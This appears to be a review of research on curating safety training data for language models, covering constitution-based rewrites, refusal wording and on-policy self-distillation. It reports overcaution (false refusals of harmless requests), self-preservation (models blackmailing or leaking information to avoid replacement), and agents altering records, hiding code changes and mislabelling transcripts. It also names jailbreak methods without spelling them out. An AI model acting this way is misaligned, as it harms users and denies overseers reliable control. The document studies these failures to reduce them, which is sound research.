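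The final response is more than 500 words long. The assistant declines to recommend a threshold because it doesn't know the grid well enough, and because the decision should involve operations staff, company leaders and perhaps regulators. It then suggests dividing the defensive measures into tiers, so that software could take easily reversible measures immediately but a human would have to approve anything that might seriously disrupt the power supply. It also says that the board's alarm over the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shouldn't be the main reason for changing the rule. All of this could appear in a good consultant's email, and the assistant mentions its own role only to explain why it won't choose the threshold.

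The researchers then removed steps to test their effects. Step 4, prompt revision, seems to have made little difference on the honeypots, since the misalignment rate without it was 2%. Without step 6, the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. Kutasov and colleagues call this a 19-fold reduction from a single step. The rate started at 22%, so the pipeline without step 6 achieved about 3 of the 21 percentage points of improvement.

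This is harder to reconcile with the honeypot experiments than it looks, because step 5 already used a temporary instruction. A temporary instruction was enough to reach 3% on the honeypots, but it achieved very little on the advice data. The results may differ because the instructions were different, or because the advice dataset had only about a tenth as many tokens. The honeypot responses also show the model itself acting in nearly the same situation as the test, so the model doesn't have to generalize as far. The published experiments don't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a curator can't assume that a method of generating responses that works on one set of prompts will work equally well on another.

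Most of these experiments used SFT because it let the researchers try many versions of a dataset quickly. The researchers report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an RL environment that rewards cheating. All of the results also depend on three honeypots. Anthropic has since found agents in simulated deployments altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and a low blackmail rate would not reveal these failures.

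### What changes in a rewrite

Kutasov and colleagues summarise their findings as "the reasons matter more than the actions". The honeypot experiments partly support this. Two datasets in which the assistant always declines produced rates of 15% and 3%, so the action alone can't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't vary only the reasons, so other changes may have contributed.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the employee at Harbour Lettings asks for advice about redating the gas certificate, and the model's first response is:

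> Don't change the date. If anyone checks, you could be fined, and so could the company.

After a rewrite with the constitution at hand, it might become:

> I'd leave the 9th on the certificate. The tenant lived there for a week with a boiler nobody had checked, and that date is the only record of it. I can see why you'd like the problem to go away, especially if the late booking was yours. Telling your manager today will be easier than explaining a false certificate later, and I can help you write the message.

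Both responses give the same advice, but the reason changes from the risk of a fine to the tenant's safety in the rewrite. The rewrite is also warmer, several times longer, and offers help. If a model trained on responses like the rewrite behaves better, any of these changes could be responsible. In other cases the rewrite may change the advice too. For instance, if the first draft for the power grid architect had recommended a 15% threshold, step 6 would have had to change that advice. The drop from 19% to 1% is therefore strong evidence that the rewriting step as a whole works, but weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

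There is still a good argument that the reasons account for much of the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of training on documents about values before post-training, distinguishes two ways safety training can fail. The training situations may not cover enough ground, or the data may be underdetermined, meaning that it fits more than one motive and the model learns the wrong one even in situations the data covers. The first gas certificate response is underdetermined because it fits both a model that cares about tenants and one that would redate the certificate if nobody was going to check. The rewrite fits the second kind of model much less well.

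The SFT loss has one term for each token of the response, which is another reason to explain decisions at length. In the fishing vessel example, most of the tokens are about propellers and repair schedules, and only a few are about the decision not to sabotage a rival. A response that works through that decision trains the model on many more tokens that matter for safety.

The trained model's behaviour fits this account too. In a sample from the blackmail test after training on difficult advice, the model considers five options, including blackmail. It rejects blackmail as manipulative and unethical, and it accepts its decommissioning because the company's leadership had the right to decide. In a sample from before this training, the model's reasoning moved quickly from an "ethical gray area" to the threat. But these are single samples, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what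 determined its choice. Extended thinking was also off in the training data, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a curator edited a model's private reasoning in the same way.

A less favorable interpretation is that the model absorbed the temporary instruction, and the visible deliberation was only a by-product. The training procedure makes a model without the instruction imitate a model with it, which is a standard way to build a prompt's effects into the weights. On this view, the combined instruction worked because it told the model to be honest and leave decisions to humans, and the trained model behaves as if that instruction were always present. One could test this by putting the instruction in the system prompt of Sonnet 4 without the fine-tuning and running the honeypots. If the rate fell to about 3% as well, the written reasons would have added little. One could also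 delete the deliberation from the generated responses and train on the rest. Kutasov and colleagues report neither experiment.

The advice data poses a problem for this interpretation, since the temporary instruction in step 5 did little on its own. The improvement came from a rewrite with the constitution in view. The constitution's content may therefore matter more than the presence of explicit reasons, or any careful second draft might have helped. To find out, researchers would need to run the same pipeline with a document unrelated to ethics.

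### A control dataset without ethics

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) did almost exactly this, adapting Anthropic's recipe to small open-weight models. Lowet was a fellow in an Anthropic research programme. The pair had Claude Opus 5 generate one dataset from Claude's constitution and another from an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook imitates the constitution's structure and tone, with sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work", but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm or AI. Its scenarios are about things like gardening and home repair.

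Both datasets went through the same steps, including the final rewrite by a new instance of Claude that could see the reference document. Each contained about 18,000 texts and 45 million tokens. The researchers removed all mentions of Claude and Anthropic, so no effect can depend on the model recognising the Claude character. They also limited stock phrases that appeared much more often in one dataset than in the other.

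They did not retrain the whole model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W$ frozen and trains a small addition to them:

$$W \leftarrow W + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. In the main experiments, the addition had about 213,000 parameters, compared with over 4 billion in the model. The researchers trained it on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and then attached it to the finished chat version. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

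In one of the tests, which comes from the same family as the blackmail scenario, the model is an email agent at a fictional company and can leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. The following table gives the range over the three seeds for this test and four others.

| Test of Qwen3.5-4B | No addition | Trained on the careful-work data | Trained on the constitution data |
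|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks information as an email agent | 39% | 39–44% | 0–4% |
| Gives in to a jailbreak that hides the request in a harmless-looking task | 24% | 39–51% | 2–3% |
| Refuses harmless requests with alarming wording | 5% | 6–13% | 17–31% |
| Passes coding tasks | 46% | 33–42% | 19–24% |
| Makes correct tool calls | 78% | 65–74% | 54–67% |

The careful-work data did not reduce leaking, so a polished style, a second draft by a strong model and general reasoning about how to do a task are not enough. The subject matter has to relate to values. The gain on the jailbreak is especially interesting because neither dataset contained jailbreaks or harmful requests.

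The control does not show that explicit reasons are necessary, because its scenarios contain no moral dilemmas and so lack good decisions under pressure as well as good reasons. A better control would keep the dilemmas and decisions and remove only the explanations. The study also does not test advice alone, because about 40 million of the 45 million tokens in each dataset are stories about AI characters.

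Lowet and Kurzeja also compared training with putting the principles in the prompt. A short system prompt about safety had no measurable effect on leaking. A summary of the constitution, about 4,900 words long, reduced it from 39% to about 21%, and training on the constitution data reduced it much further. This is some evidence that the examples convey more than an instruction would, although a model this small may not make good use of such a long prompt.

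### Side effects that look like safety

Besides LoRA, the researchers in the same study tried a method that leaves the weights alone and adds a learned vector to the model's internal activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. With this method, even the careful-work data reduced leaking, by 19 to 28 percentage points, but the share of correct tool calls also fell from 78% to 45%. The test counts a leak only if the model calls a tool to carry it out, so a model that has become bad at calling tools will appear safer. Google DeepMind had the same problem with its advice data.

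The same explanation probably doesn't account for most of the LoRA results. With the first random seed, the careful-work and constitution LoRAs lost similar amounts of tool-calling accuracy (13 and 12 percentage points), but the careful-work LoRA leaked as often as before, while the constitution LoRA almost stopped leaking.

Training on the constitution data made the model refuse many more harmless requests and pass only about half as many coding tasks as before. The careful-work data also hurt coding, but less. In an automated audit that scored six kinds of bad behaviour from 1 to 10, the constitution LoRA improved most scores but made self-preservation slightly worse, from 2.0 to a little over 3. That change is close to the margin of error and rests on ten scenarios, but it is odd because the dataset's design began with the worry that a model might take extreme action in its own interests.

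To remove some of the side effects, Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted the careful-work addition from the constitution addition:

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

where $C$ stands for the constitution and $K$ for the control. The idea is that both additions contain the effects of training on this style of synthetic text, and subtraction leaves the effects of the values. The resulting "constitutional adapter" reduced leaking about as well as the constitution LoRA did. It was a better defence against a jailbreak that escalates gradually over many turns. That attack succeeded 99% of the time against the original model, and the adapter lowered the rate by 16 to 34 points, compared with 10 to 12 for the constitution LoRA alone. Most attempts still succeeded. The subtraction did not solve the coding problem either, since the adapter's scores were 19 to 22 points below the original model's.

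Results on three other small models were broadly similar but weaker and more variable. Anthropic reported no comparable loss from the difficult advice data, which was smaller and contained no stories. A curator who copies the recipe should still test coding, tool use and false refusals alongside the honeypots, because a misalignment rate alone would not show whether these had worsened.

### Reasons in documents and reasons in responses

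*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* suggests that curators still need to put effort into the responses after explaining a principle in a set of documents. The experiments varied the models from 10 to 100 billion parameters and the documents from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. Documents that taught a motive helped when the later training data was also clear about the motive, but they did not reliably make up for later data that left the motive open or covered too few situations. Models also relied on the taught motive much less when the later training used RL instead of SFT. The documents and the responses therefore need to support each other, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that the two kinds of data work best together.

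OpenAI has also begun to put more weight on the values behind its rules. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help its models learn these values and will share results later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Until OpenAI publishes those results, the evidence for training on explained reasons comes mainly from Anthropic and from researchers who have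 adapted its method.

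## Wording a refusal

Anthropic's rewrites changed too much at once to show what any single sentence of a response contributes. Kim and Kim (2026) made much smaller edits in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split ordinary refusals into a statement and a rationale, then moved or removed one part and left the rest nearly unchanged.

They wanted to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, asking how to blow up a balloon uses the same verb as asking how to blow up a house. One of their models, trained on ordinary refusals, declined both requests. The same base model, trained on rationales alone, called blowing up a house illegal and dangerous but gave steps for inflating the balloon.

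### Six versions of one refusal

The researchers fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on training sets that each mixed 256 safety examples with 1,024 general ones. A larger Llama model first edited the safety responses into one format, a single refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of explanation. Most of the originals already resembled this format. The Llama model then produced the variants with as few further changes as possible.

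Applied to the request to redate the gas certificate, with invented wording, the main variants look like this:

| Version | Response to learn |
|---|---|
| Statement first | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. A false date would hide the late check from the tenant. It could also leave the company liable after an accident. |
| Statement last | A false date would hide the late check from the tenant. It could also leave the company liable after an accident. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
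| Statement alone | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Rationale alone | A false date would hide the late check from the tenant. It could also leave the company liable after an accident. |
| Rationale alone, generic | This kind of change would hide a problem from the person it affects. It could also leave the company liable if something went wrong. |
| Rationale alone, naming the request | Changing the gas certificate from the 9th to the 1st would hide the late check from the tenant. Backdating the certificate could also leave the company liable after an accident. |

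Kim and Kim tested the trained models on two sets of openly harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, XSTest-Safe and OKTest. An LLM judge decided whether each response complied. These are the compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training responses | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
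|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement last | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Moving the statement from the start to the end, with almost no change to the words, raised compliance on XSTest-Safe by 21 percentage points. Removing it raised compliance by 32 points. Removal raised compliance in all eight models the researchers tried, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, with gains of 19 to 37 points.

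Length doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, the average response was about as long as a bare refusal (98 characters compared with 89), and the Llama model still complied with 74% of the XSTest-Safe prompts. Adding data widened the difference. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance fell from 48% to 16% after training on bare refusals but stayed at 70% after training on rationales. A curator with a large collection of bare refusals therefore has the most to gain from editing them.

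The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because of how the judge counted refusals. On the harmless prompts, it had to mark a response as a refusal if it contained any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the response went on to answer. One printed example counts as a refusal a response about shooting a goal in football that opens with an apology for having no physical abilities and then gives useful tips. Models trained on apologies probably produce more such responses, so the 39% may understate how often users got an answer. Human annotators agreed well with the judge, but they checked only responses from the rationale-trained model.

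The released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B also complied with 85% of the XSTest-Safe prompts, and with 7% and 4% of the prompts in the two harmful sets. Meta trained it with far more data and a different process, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of refusal statements. Still, a full training process can reach a low rate of false refusals, so someone curating data for such a model may have less room for improvement than these experiments suggest.

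### The cost in safety

Training on rationales alone led to slightly more compliance with harmful requests than training on responses that put the refusal statement first. On MaliciousInstruct, the compliance rate rose from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. It rose by one percentage point for Qwen2.5-7B and did not rise for Gemma-2-9B. Training on rationales that name the request brought Mistral-7B's rate to 8%.

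Some of this increase may also come from the judge. On harmful prompts, its looser definition of compliance included indirect attempts to help, such as vague alternatives. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, the two kinds of training never differed by more than three points, and neither was consistently safer.

Kim and Kim also ran four harder safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which contain jailbreaks or a wider range of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful compliance was 20% for the Llama model trained on rationales and 21% for the one trained on statements with rationales. For the other three models, the two rates also differed by only about one point. Training on statements alone was worse for Llama (25%) and Mistral (27%). Dropping the statement therefore didn't visibly increase harmful compliance on these tests, but neither wording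 made Llama safe, since it still complied with about a fifth of the prompts. A set of 256 examples is useful for comparing wordings but not for preparing a model for release.

General skills changed little on average, but results on individual tests varied more. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on rationales alone and 76% after training on statements with rationales. The other models showed no such loss, so Qwen's may be noise.

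### Why a stock phrase spreads

In Kim and Kim's explanation, a prompt carries two signals, its meaning and its surface words. In the training data, "kill" or "steal" often appears in a request whose response opens with "I'm sorry". A model can predict that opening from the alarming word alone, without using the request's meaning. Rationales are harder to predict this way, because an explanation about counterfeit money begins differently from one about a fork in a microwave.

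To see how fixed the opening had become, the researchers measured the entropy of the first token,

$$H_1 = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the response begins with token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model always starts the same way. On AdvBench it was 0.04 for the Llama model trained with statements and 1.11 for the one trained on rationales, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. On the harmless XSTest-Safe prompts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.84. This confirms that the openings are formulaic, which is unsurprising after such training, but it doesn't show that surface words trigger them.

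In a second measurement, the researchers blanked out one token of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the first-token entropy changed. They then inspected 79 XSTest-Safe prompts by hand. The influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases for the model trained with rationales, but in only 7 for the model trained with statements. In 48 of the cases for the statement-trained model, the influence came from a risky-looking word.

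In the most direct test, Kim and Kim made five training datasets, each attaching the refusal statement only to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and using rationales alone for the rest. Attaching the statement to "shoot" lowered the Llama model's compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, but left compliance with "drug" prompts at 80%. Attaching it to "steal" lowered compliance with "steal" prompts from 64% to 52%. The effect was less specific for "money" prompts, where compliance fell from 60% to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other words, and only a little further, to 36%, when it was attached to "money". The statement seems to become tied to particular words and also to make the model more cautious in general.

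If repeating a fixed refusal statement in training makes a model refuse safe requests, repeating a harmless stock phrase should too. The researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and the Llama model's compliance on XSTest-Safe fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the refusal statement. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained with the prefix thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained without it explained how to use epoxy putty. The prefix contains no refusal, but a warning always followed it in training.

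Varying the phrase should then help, and it did somewhat. With 15 hand-written refusal statements in styles from formal to empathetic, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest-Safe rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% it reached without any statement. Mistral-7B improved from 49% to 63%, but it also complied with 10% of AdvBench instead of 1%. Gemma-2-9B stayed at 44%. Rephrasing is therefore a weaker remedy than deletion. However, all 15 statements were generic, and Kim and Kim didn't test one written for the particular request, such as "I can't put the 1st on the certificate".

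### The first few tokens

In an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to a set of harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2%. They also found that base and safety-trained models differed most in the first few tokens of their responses. This made the trained models easy to attack, because they often continued a harmful answer if an attacker supplied its first few tokens.

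They addressed this by training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later extended the effect by presenting the examples for direct preference optimization in stages, which made the model's suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100. Removing the refusal statement might also discourage the shortcut, since the model would no longer have a single opening to rely on, but Kim and Kim didn't test attacks that supply the start of a response.

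*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports the same pattern in moderately sized open-weight models that reason privately before answering, whose internal state at the first reasoning token already predicts whether they will refuse. Moving the statement to the end of a response therefore doesn't guarantee that the model weighs the request before deciding. Consistent with this, Kim and Kim found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not help the models trained with statements catch up.

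### Harmless parts of harmful prompts

Training a model to refuse associates the wording of the prompt with the wording of the response. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the role of the prompt. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, contains harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". If the training response is a refusal, the model can also learn to refuse harmless requests that contain these phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

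They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions, using a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term rewards refusing harmful prompts and the second rewards answering harmless ones. Before training, the model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts. When trained only on refusals ($\alpha = 1$), it refused all of them. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and generic harmless data, it still refused 71%, but the rate fell to 45% as further paraphrasing made the prompts less like the originals.

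*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a similar spillover during training. As a small Qwen model learned to refuse toxic prompts, it also became more likely at first to refuse harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that an update on one prompt also affects prompts that the model represents similarly.

To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the rewritten prompts. These 248 examples worked much better than about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They reduced refusals of school mathematics problems from 96% to 1%, and refusals of ordinary chat requests from 57% to 21%. Few models start out refusing nearly all mathematics problems, so most curators should expect smaller gains. The model also still refused more chat requests than it had before safety training, when it refused 5%.

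The matched examples also weakened the refusals the researchers wanted to keep. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the share the model complied with rose from 1% to 8%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the share rose from 8% to 25%. With paraphrased examples that were less similar to the harmful prompts, the model complied with fewer unsafe requests but made more false refusals, so a curator can use similarity to adjust the balance between the two errors.

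Kim and Kim used only generic harmless data, and neither group combined matched prompts with rationale-only responses. A study that did so would need to measure refusals carefully. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that would count a refusal without such a phrase as compliance.

### Answering the safe part

A curator can replace a refusal with help that the model can safely give, instead of rewording it. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have each model produce this data itself. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a plausible legitimate need, following guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restriction. It then revises its first response to serve that need. An LLM judge keeps the revision only if it is more helpful than the first response, and the researchers fine-tune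 the model to give the revised response to the original prompt.

After this training, the judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's new responses to its old ones in 90% of comparisons and the old ones in 9%. The Llama, Qwen and Phi models all improved, but neither Mistral model did. The smaller Mistral had mostly repeated its original responses when asked to revise them, so it had little good data to learn from. The same judge filtered the training data and scored the results, which could favour the method. However, two other judges mostly agreed with that judge.

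The method helps most where the original model refuses outright. Across all seven models before fine-tuning, revised responses to the most harmful prompts won an average of 63% of comparisons and lost 21%, while those to benign prompts won and lost equally often. These figures measure helpfulness, not the rate of false refusals, so they can't be compared with Kim and Kim's.

The trained models refused between 82% and 96% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and a separate safety classifier rated nearly all of their other responses to these prompts as safe. On HarmBench, the rate of harmful compliance ranged from under 1% for the larger Qwen model to 39% for the smaller Mistral. Manoranjan and colleagues attribute the high rates to weaknesses in the original models, but they don't print the original models' rates beside them.

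OpenAI has made a related change in deployed models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes RL that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards any help the model can give within safety limits. This training improved safety on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose and made responses more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3.

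### Whether users understand

A response without a refusal statement may leave the user unsure what has happened. The employee at Harbour Lettings could read that a false date would hide the late check, yet keep waiting for the new certificate. Kim and Kim measured models' behaviour but not how people interpret it.

The closest evidence on how users react to refusals comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 participants rated responses that followed one of five strategies, from flat refusal to full compliance. Among the four strategies that withheld something, participants liked flat refusals least. They preferred vague, general answers with no refusal statement, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction. Refusals with an explanation ranked between these two and did comparatively well on transparency.

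This suggests that users don't need to read "I can't" to be satisfied, but it doesn't show that they understood they were being refused. The researchers describe the vague answers as creating an illusion of compliance, and some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was missing. A rationale also differs from a vague answer because it gives reasons against the request instead of general information on the topic.

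Those reasons can be unwelcome too. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), recent models give ethical reasons in 70% of their refusals and no reason in 23%, with little hedging or apology. If a curator deletes the apology from a refusal that gives ethical reasons, only the moral criticism remains, which is especially unpleasant for someone whose request was harmless. False refusals also make it less clear to users why a model refused. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may take an occasional refusal for caution but repeated refusals for incompetence.

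One could also keep the refusal clear and improve the text around it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this without retraining, by adjusting a model's internal activations so that it still refuses but also explains itself and offers alternatives. In training data, a curator could write a rationale that names the request and end with a specific decision, such as "I'll leave the 9th on the certificate". Kim and Kim tested late statements and specific rationales separately, so we don't know how many false refusals the combination would cause.

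## Using the model's own responses or another model's

Curators rarely word every refusal themselves, so most of the wording depends on the habits of the writer they choose. The writer may be a person (as for some of LIMA's examples), another model (as for Kim and Kim's refusals) or the model in training (as for Anthropic's advice data). Responses from the model in training (the student) are on-policy data, and responses from a person or another model (a teacher) are off-policy. Strictly, data is on-policy only if the student's current version wrote it, so a stored set of its responses becomes slightly more off-policy with every update. Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher's text or token probabilities.

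### Why unfamiliar wording has side effects

Suppose the office assistant at Harbour Lettings already refuses to redate the gas certificate, and its response begins with "I". These are invented probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability before training | Error if the training response uses it | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| won't | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
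| must (as in "must decline") | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The error is $-\log p$, one term of the SFT loss. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the target's score with strength $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. If a teacher wrote "I must decline", the update raises the score of "must" with strength 0.99 and lowers that of "can't" with strength 0.90. All three openings decline the request, so the model learns nothing new about certificates, but the changed weights also affect its other conversations.

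*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such tokens "confident conflicts", because the model is sure of one token and has to learn another. When Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on about 19,000 mathematics solutions from a much larger Qwen model, its average on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5. In a pilot experiment, ignoring the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated this kind of loss. A gentler version, which gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident, kept the general average at 80.1 with almost the same gain in mathematics. Someone training a model to refuse can't simply copy this method, because the training needs to change the model's response even when it is confident that a harmful request should get "Sure".

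The damage also grows with the total distance a model moves. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of token probabilities,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model's forgetting depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. RL tends to find a solution close to the original, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away.

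A student trained on its own responses forgets less if it generates new ones during training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Their tests for forgetting included two safety benchmarks. SFT on the student's own correct responses, generated before training, still caused more forgetting than RL. Forgetting fell substantially when the student generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data.

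### Filtering the model's own responses

A student's ordinary responses to harmful requests may be unsafe. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a temporary instruction before each harmful prompt, much as Anthropic did: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The student then writes its private reasoning and a response. It answers harmless prompts without an added instruction. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest.

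For Qwen3-4B, this cut the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Training the same model instead on SafeChain, a dataset of responses from a larger DeepSeek model, slightly lowered its reasoning accuracy to 73.9% and raised its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench to 43.7%.

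The instruction matters more than the filter. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction, sampled five responses per prompt and kept only the prompts for which all five were safe, Qwen3-8B did not improve, because this procedure mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles well. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result when they filtered honeypot transcripts without changing how the model wrote them.

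A teacher of similar size to the student can still be a bad match. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on safety responses from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, its average reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points. Unfamiliar text doesn't always do this much damage. Qwen3-1.7B gave STAR-1, a set of 1,000 teacher-written examples, a perplexity of 7.35 (a typical token probability of about 14%), compared with 1.55 (about 65%) for its own ThinkSafe responses. In the same study, the model trained on STAR-1 still reasoned about as well as the original (65.0% against 64.9%), perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few to change it much.

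### Correcting the model as it writes

ThinkSafe's data comes from the student before training, so it doesn't cover the mistakes the student makes as it changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, address this with a method called OPSA. The student writes a response during training, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the same response with an extra safety instruction, $c$, in its prompt. At each token, the copy supplies the probabilities it would have used, and the student moves towards them:

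$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In practice, the researchers average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. If the student begins "Sure, here is the certificate", the copy can assign "Sure" a low probability and correct the response at that token. Where the student and the copy already agree, the student hardly changes. For harmless prompts, the researchers instruct the copy to be helpful instead.

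The copy can only teach refusals that its instruction produces. The researchers therefore wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts for which it changed the original model's response from unsafe to safe. They tested three instructions, with flip rates from 9% to 78%, on three models. On every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to less harmful behaviour after training.

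Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SafeChain and their own run of ThinkSafe, using the same source of prompts. Averaged over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their results were:

| Training | Harmful responses | False refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain, from a larger model | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
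| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA kept nearly all of the reasoning ability on average, although the smallest Qwen model lost 3.7 points. False refusals also increased for Qwen3-1.7B, from none to 21% of a set of harmless, natural-sounding prompts.

On-policy training may explain only part of OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe, because OPSA also used the best of 30 instructions, a separate instruction for harmless prompts and the copy's full probabilities instead of single sampled tokens. ThinkSafe reduced reasoning ability more in Fu and colleagues' tests than in Lee and colleagues' tests, possibly because Fu and colleagues retrained all the weights while Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

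An independent rerun supports the safety gain but not the reasoning gain. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each method, OPSA and ThinkSafe. On average, the OPSA models resisted 93% of harmful prompts and the ThinkSafe models 81%, but their reasoning scores differed by no more than 0.1 points. The OPSA models also had a higher rate of false refusals (9.9% against 3.2%). In the same rerun, training on STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score by 5.5 points, whereas Lee and colleagues had found no loss. The harm from a teacher's text evidently depends on the training setup too.

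The same study shows that on-policy training can still teach irrelevant style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the training signal, and 71% of those tokens involved punctuation, function words or other differences unrelated to safety. These differences arose because the copy writes differently when it has a safety instruction. The copy also became much worse at steering a response back to safety as the student's unsafe opening got longer. Training only on safety-related tokens, and on shorter responses at first, made all three models safer than OPSA had and slightly better at reasoning.

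OPSA works best against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer. After OPSA training, these attacks never succeeded against two of the Qwen models. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. None of these tests involved an agent with tools, so they don't show which kind of data would work better against blackmail.

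On-policy training also takes much longer. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a simpler version of on-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including data generation. ThinkSafe took 3.45 hours with a KL term that kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. With this term, it was slightly safer than the on-policy version and had nearly the same reasoning score. A curator with little compute can therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed dataset.

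### When self-training makes a model less safe

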